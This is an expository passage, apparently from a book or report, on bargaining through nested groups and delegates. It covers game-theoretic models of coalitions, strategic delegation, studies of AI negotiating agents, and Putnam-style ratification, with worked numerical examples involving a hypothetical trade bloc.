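The groups discussed so far have existed from the start. If parties can instead form groups freely, some may prefer to stay out and benefit from what the others do, which can leave everyone with less than full cooperation would give. In *Efficiency in face of externalities when binding hierarchical agreements are possible*, Heitzig (2011) asks whether the outcome improves if groups can also make agreements with one another. In this model, a group that has signed an agreement becomes a single negotiator, which may join others in a larger group, and so on.

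One of Heitzig's examples concerns a public good, such as cleaning up a shared gulf. Let *Q* be the total amount of cleaning, and let the benefit to all the nations together be 1 per unit. A negotiator whose members receive a fraction *b* of the benefit gets *bQ*. The price of cleaning rises with demand and equals *Q*, so a negotiator who buys an amount *q* pays *qQ*. Its payoff is (*b* − *q*)*Q*. If it takes the other purchases as given, it buys until *b* − *q* = *Q*, which makes its payoff *Q*². Adding up this condition for *n* negotiators gives 1 − *Q* = *nQ*, so *Q* = 1/(*n* + 1) and each negotiator's payoff is

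1/(*n* + 1)².

The size of a negotiator's group does not appear in this formula. Identical firms that compete by choosing how much to produce for a market with a linear demand curve receive the same payoffs, up to a constant factor.

| Negotiators left | Amount of cleaning | Payoff to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1/4 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| Two | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| One | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

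Suppose nations A, B and C benefit equally, and A and B form a pair. If the talks end there, C buys no cleaning and still gets 1/9, while A and B divide their 1/9 and get 1/18 each. They would have done better apart, with 1/16 each. But if the pair can then negotiate with C, the two sides can divide the full 1/4 equally. C then gets 1/8, and A and B get 1/16 each.

Three nations do not need this second step to cooperate fully. A nation that left a three-way agreement would expect the other two to separate too, which would reduce its payoff from 1/12 to 1/16. Vohra and Ray note that this prospect removes the threat of a firm leaving a cartel of three identical firms. In one of Heitzig's models, the chance of further agreements makes the immediate three-way deal unstable, because each nation would rather be the one that stays out and gets 1/8. The final total is the same, but the shares are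 unequal.

For five farsighted nations, a model predicts two pairs and a nation on its own if they make no further agreements. That leaves three negotiators and a total of 3/16. Further agreements raise the total to 1/4, and how the nations divide it depends on how they negotiate.

Heitzig proves that the five nations will agree at once on equal shares of 1/20 if four conditions hold. Payoffs must depend only on the number of negotiators, the total must be largest when only one negotiator remains, whoever rejects a proposal must make the next one, and the parties must lose almost nothing by waiting. If one nation stayed out in the hope that the other four would unite, the others would stay out too, and all five would resume negotiating. Heitzig also shows that when the parties differ from one another, at least one equilibrium still leads to full agreement without delay, provided a further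 technical condition holds.

A second model has no fixed order of proposals and is based on which groups would break up. The negotiators still reach full cooperation, but over four rounds, with two of them joining together in each. In one possible result, the five nations get 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and 1/64. Before the talks begin, each nation's expected share is 1/20, but the nation that joins last gets eight times as much as each of the two that joined first.

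These results assume that nobody can cancel an agreement. Heitzig proves that if all the signatories of an agreement can cancel it together, *n* parties who change only one agreement at a time still reach full agreement in at most 2*n* − 3 steps. Heitzig thinks the same is likely when parties can change several agreements at once, but does not prove it.

Vohra and Ray show what can happen when groups stop bargaining after the first round. In their example, three identical countries control pollution, everyone benefits from the total effort, and each country's cost rises steeply with its own effort. Full cooperation is worth 10.39, or 3.46 each. A country that leaves gets 3.50, because the other two still find it worthwhile to cooperate with each other. The full total is too small to give all three countries 3.50, so one leaves and the total falls to 9.27. A further agreement between the pair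 and the third country could restore the lost 1.13. If the two sides split it equally, the country that left would end up with 4.06 and the others with 3.17 each. This makes leaving even more attractive, and all three countries might waste time waiting for the other two to form the pair.

Heitzig's optimistic results also require everyone to know the payoffs, money to move freely, and agreements to be binding. Members of a group have to agree in advance on a formula for dividing its earnings, because they won't know the amount until the later rounds are over. A1, A2 and A3 would settle how to divide whatever nation A eventually gets, and their national delegate could then try to get as much as possible. Finally, members of a group may not sign separate agreements with outsiders. The port agreement that D offered A1 breaks this condition, since a city with its own offer from D can demand a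 larger share or refuse the formula.

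## How the choice of delegate changes the deal

A principal can sometimes get more from a deal by choosing a delegate whose preferences differ from its own, which economists call strategic delegation. Rules for dividing the gains from a deal usually assume that each delegate wants what its principal wants.

In the talks between nation A's cities, for example, A1 pays 3 million to A2 under the Nash solution. The tariff cut costs A2 2 million, so the city ends up 1 million ahead. Suppose A2's council appoints a delegate who believes the cut would cost the city 3.5 million. The three delegates now see a surplus of 6 − 3.5 − 1 = 1.5 million, and an equal split gives A2 a payment of 3.5 + 0.5 = 4 million. Its true loss is still 2 million, so A2 ends up 2 million ahead, while A1 and A3 gain only half a million each. In general, if the delegate overestimates the loss by *k* million, where *k* is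 less than 3, A2's real gain is 1 + 2*k*/3 million.

The council could lie about its loss, but A1 might call the bluff. That wouldn't work against a delegate who really would walk away from 3 million. But as with exaggerated claims, the deal fails if A2 and A3 both use this method and together demand more than A1 would pay.

### When both sides choose biased delegates

Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, worked out what happens when two nations both delegate strategically. Each nation has one unit of resources to divide between something only it enjoys, such as health care, and something both enjoy, such as lower carbon emissions. If the nations spend *x*₁ and *x*₂ on emissions, the first nation's payoff is

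*θ* ln(1 − *x*₁) + *x*₁ + *x*₂,

where *θ* measures how much it cares about health care. Acting alone, a nation does best by spending 1 − *θ* on emissions, because it ignores the benefit to its neighbour. With *θ* = 0.2 in both nations, each spends 0.8. If their leaders met and bargained, they would agree on 0.9 each.

Instead, each leader appoints a citizen, who may have a different *θ*, to do the bargaining. The result depends on whether the leaders or the delegates set their own nations' spending if the talks fail.

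| Who negotiates | Delegates' *θ* | Each nation's spending on emissions | Each nation's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| The leaders themselves | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Delegates, with leaders in control if talks fail | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Delegates, who keep control if talks fail | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

If talks broke down, a delegate with a *θ* of 0.5 who kept control would spend only half the nation's resources on emissions. That prospect makes the other side's delegate more willing to concede. But both leaders appoint such delegates, so neither gains an advantage. The delegates care much less about emissions than their nations do, and they agree on less spending than the nations would have chosen without talks. The leaders face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by delegating strategically whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither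 did.

When the leaders take back control after negotiations break down, both are better off than without talks, because either could have negotiated in person. At least one of them still does worse than if both had negotiated in person.

This suggests limiting a delegate's mandate to negotiation. But in a second essay by Segendorff, the leaders can choose how much power to hand over, and they hand over all of it. If one side alone limited its delegate's power, it would only weaken its own position, so the two sides would have to agree on the limit before they appointed anyone. The results depend on this payoff formula and assume that each side knows the preferences of the other's delegate.

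### How the voting rule affects the choice

Since Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s, bargaining theorists have mostly predicted that principals will appoint delegates who favour the status quo, because such delegates need an agreement less. Some political economists predict the opposite. In their models, a majority forms among the representatives who are easiest to please, so voters choose a delegate who favours change to avoid being left out of the majority. Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, showed that either prediction can be right, depending on the share of votes a decision needs.

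In Harstad's model, many districts decide whether to carry out a joint project and who pays for it. A district that values the project at *v* appoints a delegate who values it at *v* + *d*. The bias *d* is negative for a delegate who favours the status quo and positive for an enthusiast. Chance then determines the project's cost and local benefits. A randomly chosen delegate assembles a coalition just large enough to win the vote. Its members negotiate a proposal, which can tax each outvoted district up to a fixed limit.

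Within the coalition, delegates who value the project more pay more. Lowering *d* by 1 million therefore saves the district 1 million, provided its delegate is in the coalition. But the coalition consists of the delegates who value the project most, since they need the least compensation. A reluctant delegate may therefore be left out, in which case the district pays the full tax.

Districts choose reluctant delegates when a decision needs nearly all the votes, and enthusiastic ones when a small majority is enough. When nearly all the votes are needed, a district loses little by being left out of the majority, because there are few outvoted districts to tax and many winners to share the proceeds.

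The figures in the table come from Harstad's formulas under one set of assumptions. The average project breaks even. A project's common cost varies by up to 3 million per district in either direction, and local benefits vary by up to 0.75 million. The coalition can tax each outvoted district up to 1 million, and the delegate who assembles the coalition keeps half of its surplus.

| Votes needed | Average bias of delegates | Projects that pass |
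|---|---|---|
| Half | +1.125 million | Those that lose up to 1.5 million per district, and all better ones |
| Two thirds | −0.25 million | Those that at least break even |
| All | −2 million | Those that gain at least 2 million per district |

With a two-thirds rule, the bloc would approve exactly the projects that are worth having, even though its delegates are biased. The winning coalition ignores the losses of the outvoted third, so unbiased delegates would approve too many projects. The biased delegates' reluctance exactly offsets this. If local benefits vary over a range *h* and a decision needs a share *m* of the votes, the average bias under the best rule is −*h*(1 − *m*)/2, which here is −1.5 × (1/3)/2 = −0.25. A well-chosen voting rule therefore leads to good decisions without requiring districts to choose delegates sincerely. If they did choose sincerely, the best rule in this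 model would be unanimity, which the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued for in 1896.

The best size of majority to require also depends on the circumstances. If the coalition could take more from outvoted districts, districts would choose more enthusiastic delegates, and correcting for that would require a larger majority. If the same coalition stayed in power whatever the subject, enthusiasm would not help a delegate join it, so districts would choose more reluctant delegates and a smaller majority would be better.

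Harstad thinks the theory fits a common view that ministers in the Council of the European Union, which usually needs large majorities or unanimity, are more attached to the status quo than members of the European Parliament. This is weak evidence for the theory, since ministers may be cautious for other reasons, such as having to carry out the laws they pass. The model also assumes a very large number of districts, so its figures are only a rough guide for a bloc of three nations.

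### Why AI makes biased delegates cheap

A biased human delegate can do damage at home, because the ministers who meet in the Council also run departments. A minister who is stubborn about farm trade abroad may be just as stubborn about farm policy at home. In an extension of the model, Harstad sets the cost of a bias *d* at *cd*²/2, where *c* rises with the number of domestic decisions the minister makes. If the districts need unanimity and nobody gains from making the first offer, the average bias is −3/(1 + *c*) million for the same spread of projects as before. Only projects worth at least 1 million per district pass when *c* is 2, and none pass when *c* is 0, which makes the average bias −3 million.

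An AI delegate that nation A uses only for talks in the bloc makes no domestic decisions, so its *c* is close to zero. The model ends in complete deadlock partly because it has many districts, each too small to worry that its own delegate will block the project. Harstad notes that principals would be more careful if there were fewer districts. Even so, an AI delegate removes one of the main reasons for governments to send delegates who resemble them.

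A council can also get a biased AI delegate much more easily than a biased human one. If it wants a stubborn human, it has to recruit one and then work with that person. It can make an AI delegate stubborn for a single negotiation by adding a sentence to its instructions, then delete that sentence afterwards.

But this flexibility weakens the tactic. In both Segendorff's and Harstad's models, the other side can see what a delegate wants. The appointment of a famous hardliner is public and awkward to reverse. A prompt is private, and the council can rewrite it in seconds, so A1 would have little reason to believe that A2's delegate cannot accept less than 4 million. The council could publish the instructions or have a third party lock them until the talks end. Otherwise, a stubborn delegate may be more likely to cause a breakdown than to win a concession.

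Nesting makes biased delegates more damaging. Suppose A2's delegate reports a loss of 3.5 million, and nation A's delegate believes it. Nation A appears to gain 1.5 million from the tariff cut instead of 3 million. If nations B and C would together lose 2 million, the bloc calculates a net loss of 0.5 million and rejects a cut that would have gained it 1 million. A2 could avoid this by reporting its true loss to the nation and using the biased delegate only to bargain over compensation. But if A1 learned the true figure, it would know that A2's council had a reason to replace the delegate and settle for less.

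### Choosing agents as a game

The best agent for one side often depends on which agent the other side uses. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, therefore treat the choice of agent as a game that the principals play before their agents meet. In one invented example, two parties negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong model or one that is cheaper to run, and the second party can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. Strong models increase the total gain, and the tool also improves the second party's share. Each cell in the table gives the first party's payoff and then the second's.

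| Second party's choice | First party: strong model | First party: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap model | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Strong model and tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model and tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first party does better with the cheap model, and the second with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other party does. They end up with 3.90 each, although both would have earned more with strong models and no tool.

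The platform that hosts the talks could ban the tool. Both parties would still choose cheap models, but their total payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. The second party's payoff would fall from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would probably resist the ban unless the first party shared some of its gain of 0.72.

The parties may also need to coordinate on a message format. In another example, both parties gain if their agents use the same format, but one earns 5 from ordinary language and 3 from structured messages, and the other earns the reverse. If the formats differ, each loses 2. If each party chooses at random, with the best probabilities for that situation, it expects to earn only about 0.92. A mediator who tossed a coin and recommended one format to both would raise this to 4, and neither party would gain by ignoring the recommendation.

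Madmon and Tennenholtz also used average results from simulated bargaining between 13 language models. If each side picked the best model against the other's choice, they would end up with two versions of Claude Sonnet. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models, except for one outdated version, raised the total payoff by about 11 per cent. If the outdated version was allowed, both sides could end up using it, which gave a worse result than having no limit. Recommending pairs of models and rewarding both sides for complying raised the total by about 30 per cent, with rewards worth about 10 per cent of the original total. The models are old, but the example of the outdated version shows why a bloc that wants to give its members a list of approved agents would have to test the combinations they might choose, as well as each agent by itself.

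### How much to tell the delegate

An agent can also differ from its principal because the principal has not told it enough. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models two people who each brief an AI representative. The representative starts from a default guess about what people want and moves towards its principal's real preference as the principal reveals more. The decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Each person wants a decision close to their own preference, but briefing takes time and reduces their privacy, so neither reveals everything.

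Suppose two cities use agents whose default is a tariff of 7 per cent, and both councils want 10. Each council briefs its agent, and the briefing covers a share *α* of the distance from the default to the council's real preference. A council's loss is the squared difference between the decision and its ideal tariff, plus a briefing cost of −ln(1 − *α*), one of the cost functions used in the simulations. Each council then chooses *α* = 2/3, partly relying on the other to push the tariff up, and the cities agree on 9 per cent. If one council wants 10 and the other wants 4, each chooses *α* = 8/9 to stop the other from pulling the decision away from its ideal, and they agree on 7 per cent, halfway between their real preferences.

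Two cities that agree may therefore get a decision that suits neither of them, because each leaves the explaining to the other. Nation A could reduce this problem by paying for the briefings. But in the model, people cannot lie to their representatives. A real council that expected its delegate to stay near the default could exaggerate by asking for 11.5 per cent in the hope of getting 10.

### Access to advisers, coaches and delegates

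In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours, which were worth different amounts to different players, and knew only what the chips were worth to them. Players took turns to propose a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of optional AI help. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who could not stop it. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

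Forty-four per cent of players said they would want the adviser in future, 19 per cent the delegate, 15 per cent the coach and 21 per cent no help. One player who chose the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

In an earlier study with the same rules and no AI, groups achieved 53.7 per cent of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the adviser and 2.6 for the coach. The delegate's effect was the only statistically significant one (*p* = 0.033), but it was no longer significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10), so the result is only suggestive.

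Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how people used the AI's help. Accepted trades that began with AI help created more joint gain than trades people proposed on their own. The delegate's proposals always reached the other players unchanged, but players with an adviser used it for only 55 per cent of their proposals and changed 29 per cent of its recommendations, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5 per cent of players with a coach changed their offer after its comments.

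This explanation is incomplete. Players with access to the delegate used it for less than half of their proposals, yet their groups did slightly better than all-AI groups had done in simulations (about 62 per cent of the maximum, against 59.5), though the gap could easily be chance. Trades that people proposed without help were also better in the delegate games than in the other two. The delegates' offers may have improved everyone's play, or the better bargainers may have chosen to play without help when the alternative was a delegate. The adviser and coach were also at a disadvantage because the AI's response took up about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn.

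Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the delegate announces each move and carries it out unless its principal objects within a set time. A2's council could use this for routine offers, but the council would need more time than a chip trader to decide whether to object.

### Separating the model, its maker and its instructions

A principal who hires an AI delegate chooses a company, one of its models, and a set of instructions. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tried to separate the effects of these three choices in 9,840 negotiations between AI agents. A seller and a buyer negotiated how many units the buyer would order and what it would pay in total. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The two sides had up to ten rounds, and delay made a deal less valuable. The nine models were a weak, a middling and a strong one from each of OpenAI, Google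 and Alibaba.

When bargaining with copies of themselves, the strong models captured 98.9 per cent of the available gain and the weak models 91.0 per cent. In 19.2 per cent of the weak models' negotiations, one side accepted a contract it should have expected to lose money on, despite instructions to refuse. The strong models never did this. Most of the bad contracts came from the only two models that did not reason before answering. A council with an older or cheaper delegate should therefore have separate software check each contract before signing.

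The company that made the model affected how the buyer and seller divided the gain. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 with Google's and 70 with Alibaba's. Tests between companies indicate that Alibaba's high figure is mainly due to poor selling rather than excellent buying. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 per cent of the gain when it sold to the other companies' strongest models. Google's strongest model got 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller.

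When both models came from the same company, the stronger one claimed a larger share. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 65 per cent when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini and 52 per cent when it bought from it. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which employees' agents traded real belongings, also suggests that strength helps. Liang and Xu report that more capable agents sold for more and bought for less, with no human stepping in during the negotiations. All the agents were versions of Claude, so the experiment could not show whether a capable model from one company would beat a weaker model from another. Alibaba's strongest model is a reason to doubt that it always would.

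Instructions about patience had the largest effect on how the two sides divided the gain. Each agent was told how much value a deal would lose per round for each side. When the seller lost much more from delay than the buyer, the buyer got 71 per cent of the gain. When the losses were reversed, it got 40 per cent. Economic theory predicts 91 and 13 per cent, so the models divided the gain more evenly than fully rational bargainers would. Four factors, which did not include the model's maker, together explained only 15 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90 per cent of the explained part.

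A principal can use these instructions to overstate or understate how much value a deal loses through delay, which is a simple form of strategic delegation. When a deal really kept 90 per cent of its value each round, sellers did best on average by telling their agents the truth, whichever model they used. But five of the nine models did better as buyers when the principal exaggerated the loss. When a deal kept only 70 per cent of its value, seven of the nine did better as sellers when the principal understated the loss. These results suggest that pretending to be patient, the standard advice in bargaining theory, can backfire with some models.

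The experiment favoured such tactics because both agents received both sides' figures and had no reason to doubt them. The other side's instructions also stayed fixed, so it never exaggerated in return. Liang and Xu expect the exact shares to change as companies update their models. A council about to negotiate would learn more from a few hundred practice negotiations with the models it expects to face than from a general ranking.

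### Telling an agent whom it represents

An ordinary instruction such as "you represent an industrial city" can also change what a delegate does. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested this with four agents: an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly, without seeing the others' choices. In some runs, the agents received a description of their role's identity and motives. In others, they received only the role's name and an instruction to act strategically. The researchers also varied whether the agents saw a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. They used 53 scenarios and four fairly small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

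In 12 of the scenarios, the payoffs favoured the environmentally harmful choices, and no agent could gain by switching if all the others made the harmful choice. Agents with identity descriptions almost never all made the harmful choice, even when they had the payoff table. When they had the table but no descriptions, Alibaba's smaller Qwen model reached that outcome in 65 per cent of runs and the larger one in 90 per cent. Llama and Mistral never reached it under any condition.

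The other 41 scenarios, where the payoffs favoured environmental cooperation, make it doubtful that the Qwen models follow the payoffs when nobody tells them who they are. With the table and no identity descriptions, the larger Qwen model reached the cooperative outcome in only 16.6 per cent of runs, compared with 96.1 per cent when it had neither the table nor the descriptions. A model that followed the payoffs should have done well in both kinds of scenario. This model may instead have taken "act strategically" as a cue to choose whatever sounded selfish.

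The wording of the identity descriptions also mattered. Across seven versions with the same payoffs, a typical scenario produced more than two different outcomes. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording, but if the council describes A2 as a proud manufacturing city, its delegate might turn down compensation that the council would have accepted. The council can test for this by giving the delegate the same figures under several descriptions, including a false one, and checking whether the delegate's decisions change.

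### Trade talks between simulated countries

A delegate can also reach an agreement that turns out badly once the parties carry it out. *TradeWar*, by Kong, Yang and Hou (2026), simulates six countries that trade for five years and negotiate once a year. Their agents bargain in ordinary language over tariffs and how much of a product one country will buy from another. A deal takes effect only if both sides sign it and a program can turn it into valid terms. The simulation then calculates what the exporters can deliver and scores each country on growth, inflation, unemployment, its trade balance and its supply of critical goods.

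In this simulation, a deal between two countries can affect others. Suppose D buys 50 per cent of a part from nation A, 30 per cent from B and 20 per cent from C, and then promises C 40 per cent. The simulation divides the remaining 60 per cent between A and B in the old proportions, which leaves A with 37.5 per cent and B with 22.5 per cent, although neither took part in the talks. If C can produce only enough for 30 per cent, D also ends up short of parts.

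An agent told to reason step by step reached agreement in 75 per cent of its negotiations, but its economic score was only 57.1 out of 100. TACTIC, which the researchers designed for the task, scored 68.8. It keeps notes on its partners and on what earlier deals delivered, and checks whether terms are feasible before signing. Over 20 repetitions of the five years, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that could not carry lessons from one repetition to the next reached 65.2.

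The same researchers built both the test and the winning agent, so TACTIC's lead may be smaller in other settings. But their results give councils a good reason not to judge a delegate by how often it reaches agreement. A2's council could ask its delegate to record what each deal was supposed to deliver, then compare that with what had arrived a year later.

### From one person's delegate to a city's

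*Choose Your Agent* and *Project Deal* tested delegates for individuals. The supply-chain agents represented firms, but each had a single profit formula, so their task was much like representing one person. *TradeWar* comes closest to testing delegates for collectives, though each of its countries is a single player with a fixed score. The identity experiment included a government, but no real government gave it instructions. None of these experiments tested a delegate for a group whose members disagreed.

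Findings about the agents' own abilities should carry over fairly well to cities. A model that accepts loss-making contracts for a shop will probably accept them for a city, and a model that concedes too much as a seller will probably do so when selling a port lease. The stakes may be larger for a city because it signs such leases rarely. Someone whose agent sells a bicycle too cheaply can look up what others paid, but A1 may have no comparable lease to check.

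Findings about how principals use their agents are less likely to carry over. Players in the chip game knew exactly what their chips were worth, so they usually lost money when they cut back a good proposal. Neither A2's council nor its delegate knows exactly what a deal is worth to residents. When the council changes an offer, it may be correcting a mistake about what residents want, which would improve the delegate's fidelity even if it reduced the measured gain. The chip game's measure of success, the total gain, is also less suitable for a collective, because a national delegate could raise nation A's total with a deal that benefits A1 but harms A3.

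Strategic delegation may be more tempting for a collective than for a single person, because the people who choose the delegate do not bear all the risk. If A2's stubborn delegate causes the tariff talks to fail, the factory workers who oppose the cut keep their protection from imports and lose only the compensation they might have received. The workshop owners lose the chance to buy cheaper machinery. A council that answers mainly to the workers might therefore choose a more stubborn delegate than a council that weighed everyone's losses would. The council could get some of the same bargaining advantage by giving residents the right to reject the deal, even with a delegate who shares the city's real preferences.

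## Getting the deal accepted at home: ratification at two and three levels

If A2's residents can reject a deal, the city's delegate has to satisfy them as well as the other side. Ratification is when a principal accepts or rejects what its delegate has agreed. A bloc may need several ratifications, because national parliaments, and sometimes councils below them, vote on the deal the bloc's delegate brings back from D.

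### Putnam's two-level game

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) compared an international negotiator to someone playing on two game boards at once. At Level I, negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. Ratification need not involve a formal vote. If trade unions in an indebted country refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government agreed with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has failed. Both sides must ratify the same text, so constituents can only accept or reject it, and any amendment reopens the talks.

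A side's win-set is the set of all agreements its constituents would ratify. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap. Before the Falklands War, Britain or Argentina rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. In Putnam's account, war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that their win-sets did not overlap.

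When a negotiator promises more than the constituents will ratify, Putnam calls the resulting breach involuntary defection. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports, but Congress refused. The other side may struggle to tell this from cheating, because a negotiator who has changed their mind can blame the legislature. D would therefore want to know whether A2's delegate can deliver what it offers.

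Domestic politics can also make a deal possible. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to extra public spending worth 1 per cent of its national income, Japan promised faster growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, posed as reluctant while privately favouring the spending. These minorities probably would not have won without the summit.

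### How each veto changes the range of deals

Suppose the bloc and D next negotiate a cut in the bloc's tariff on ships' engines. Yards in A1 build these engines, so this time the port could lose from a deal. A cut of 0 leaves the tariff unchanged and a cut of 100 abolishes it. In return, D would buy more of the bloc's farm produce, but D's parliament will ratify only if the cut is at least 40. The parliaments of A, B and C want the farm trade and will accept cuts of up to 70, 60 and 80 respectively.

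If all three nations must ratify, any cut from 40 to 60 can pass, because B has the lowest limit, at 60. If two are enough, A and C can approve a cut of up to 70 against B's wishes. Nation A's limit falls to that of A1's council if A cannot ratify without the council's consent.

| Who must ratify | A1 has no veto | A1 accepts at most 50 | A1 accepts at most 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three nations | 40 to 60 | 40 to 50 | No deal |
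| Any two nations | 40 to 70 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 |

Under unanimity, one city out of nine can block the deal for the whole bloc. If approval by two nations is enough, B and C can go ahead without nation A, and A1's veto only lowers the ceiling from 70 to 60. A1 could then face a cut it voted against.

A side payment can restore a deal. Suppose all three nations must ratify, A1's limit is 35, and each point above that costs the city 0.2 million a year. A yearly payment of *s* million to the city raises its limit to 35 + 5*s*. One million is just enough for a cut of 40, and two million makes any cut from 40 to 45 possible. If the rest of nation A would gain 4 million a year from a cut of 40, it could pay A1 one million and still be 3 million ahead. D wouldn't have to agree, because the payment does not change the treaty.

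A1 gives up its veto when it ratifies, but Nation A could stop paying in any later budget. Before it votes, the council should therefore ask for the money to be put in a fund, or for a law that is hard to repeal. Nation A should allow for the chance that the council has exaggerated its limit.

### Whether tied hands get better terms

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a negotiator can gain from being visibly unable to concede. A delegate who can truthfully say "I could never get it accepted at home" is harder to push into concessions. Political scientists call this idea the Schelling conjecture. During talks on the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned Panama that the treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators.

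The engine talks show when it holds. Suppose the bloc's delegate bargains for the most reluctant nation, B, and both sides value every point equally. The bloc gains 60 − *x* from a cut of *x*, and D gains *x* − 40. The Nash solution is *x* = 50, where the product of the two gains is largest. Now suppose A1 can veto any cut above a set limit. A limit of 50 changes nothing, because the deal can still pass. A limit of 45 moves the deal to 45 and raises the bloc's gain from 10 points to 15. A limit of 39 leaves both sides with nothing, because D would lose from any cut below 40.

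The bloc may not know D's minimum when it binds itself with a veto. Suppose that minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 50, and both sides learn it during the talks. Without a veto, each side gains 10 points on average. With a veto fixed at 45, the talks fail one time in four. The bloc's average gain still rises to 11.25 points, but D's falls to about 5.6, so their combined average gain falls by more than 3 points. D could also ask its own parliament to set a tougher minimum, and if both sides keep tightening their limits, the win-sets may stop overlapping.

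In most models, a ratifier affects the deal only if it prefers the status quo to the deal the negotiators would have reached without it. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, objects that these models treat every offer as final. In Humphreys' model, two negotiators take turns proposing deals, and a ratifier on one side can refuse an offer and wait for the next, even though it prefers any deal to none. If it is worthwhile for the ratifier to wait for its own negotiator's offer, its side usually gets better terms, whichever negotiator makes the proposal. A patient ratifier has more influence because it loses less by waiting.

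The ratifier has no effect if the negotiators are dividing money and the ratifier gets none either way. It can harm both negotiators when they are impatient and their interests already mostly agree. In one of Humphreys' examples, the negotiators would get payoffs of 9 and 10 without a ratifier. To satisfy the ratifier, one of them makes a concession on a second subject that the other negotiator dislikes, and the payoffs fall to about 8.3 and 9.7.

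Humphreys also found that the effect of a disagreement at home depends on its subject. A1's council helps the bloc's delegate if it is tougher than the delegate on the tariff, which is what the bloc and D are arguing about. The council hurts the delegate if it mainly wants to change a safety standard that both negotiators like, because D can then win the council's vote by conceding the standard, and the delegate gains nothing from that concession.

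Evidence from real bargaining supports a weaker version of the conjecture. In an experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), people could commit themselves before an ultimatum game, in which one player makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses. Responders took advantage of commitments, but less than theory predicts. In negotiations over EU treaties, governments with tough parliaments and moderate divisions at home have tended to do best, while highly divided governments have done badly. This pattern partly fits Schelling's argument. Highly divided governments may do badly because they can't tell anyone what they could ratify.

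### The threshold for approval and inequality at home

Most countries give each region a share in a vote rather than a veto. *Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo, 2024) models two groups dividing a fixed surplus, where a set share of each group's members must approve the division. In the model, a group's size doesn't affect how much it gets, as in Chae and Heidhues' rule for bargaining between groups, but a group gets more when a larger share of its members must approve.

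In the Marriner S. Eccles Institute's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*, Sethi explained how the US Senate's two-thirds threshold for treaties makes it harder for Canada to play the states off against one another. If a simple majority of senators could approve a treaty, Canada could propose a deal that was good for 26 states and ignore the other 24. Under the two-thirds rule, the deal has to attract 34 states.

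It also reduces inequality between the members. Suppose D has to win over the bloc's nine cities, and each city that D needs holds out for 1 million.

| Cities that must approve | Cost to D | Cities that get nothing | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 5 million | Four | 0.44 |
| Six of nine | 6 million | Three | 0.33 |
| All nine | 9 million | None | 0 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group gets everything. The table simplifies the model by fixing the price of a vote. In practice, cities that feared being left out would settle for less than 1 million, which would make a low threshold even worse for the bloc.

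Sethi and Yoo also let a subgroup control its side's proposals. Members outside the subgroup know they will never draft a deal in their own favour, so they accept less, and the group's total falls. Inequality rises, though less if the subgroup is large. If the bloc let nation A alone instruct its AI delegate, D could win the consent of B's and C's cities by offering them less. Giving a few members control therefore has a different effect from appointing a stubborn delegate, which can raise a principal's share.

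Sethi and Yoo's real example is a 1944 treaty in which the United States and Mexico divided the water of several rivers. The United States got more water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and gave Mexico more from the Colorado, which mostly supplied Californian farmers. Tom Connally, who chaired the Senate committee that handled much of the negotiation, was from Texas. The treaty still needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could favour one state over another. The case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because nobody knows what treaty a different committee would have produced.

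The model assumes a surplus worth dividing, so it shows little of the main danger of a high threshold. In the engine talks, requiring all nine cities to approve would protect each city, but a single council with a limit of 35 could leave all nine with nothing to divide.

### The Canada agreement and Wallonia's veto

A European trade agreement goes through up to five steps.

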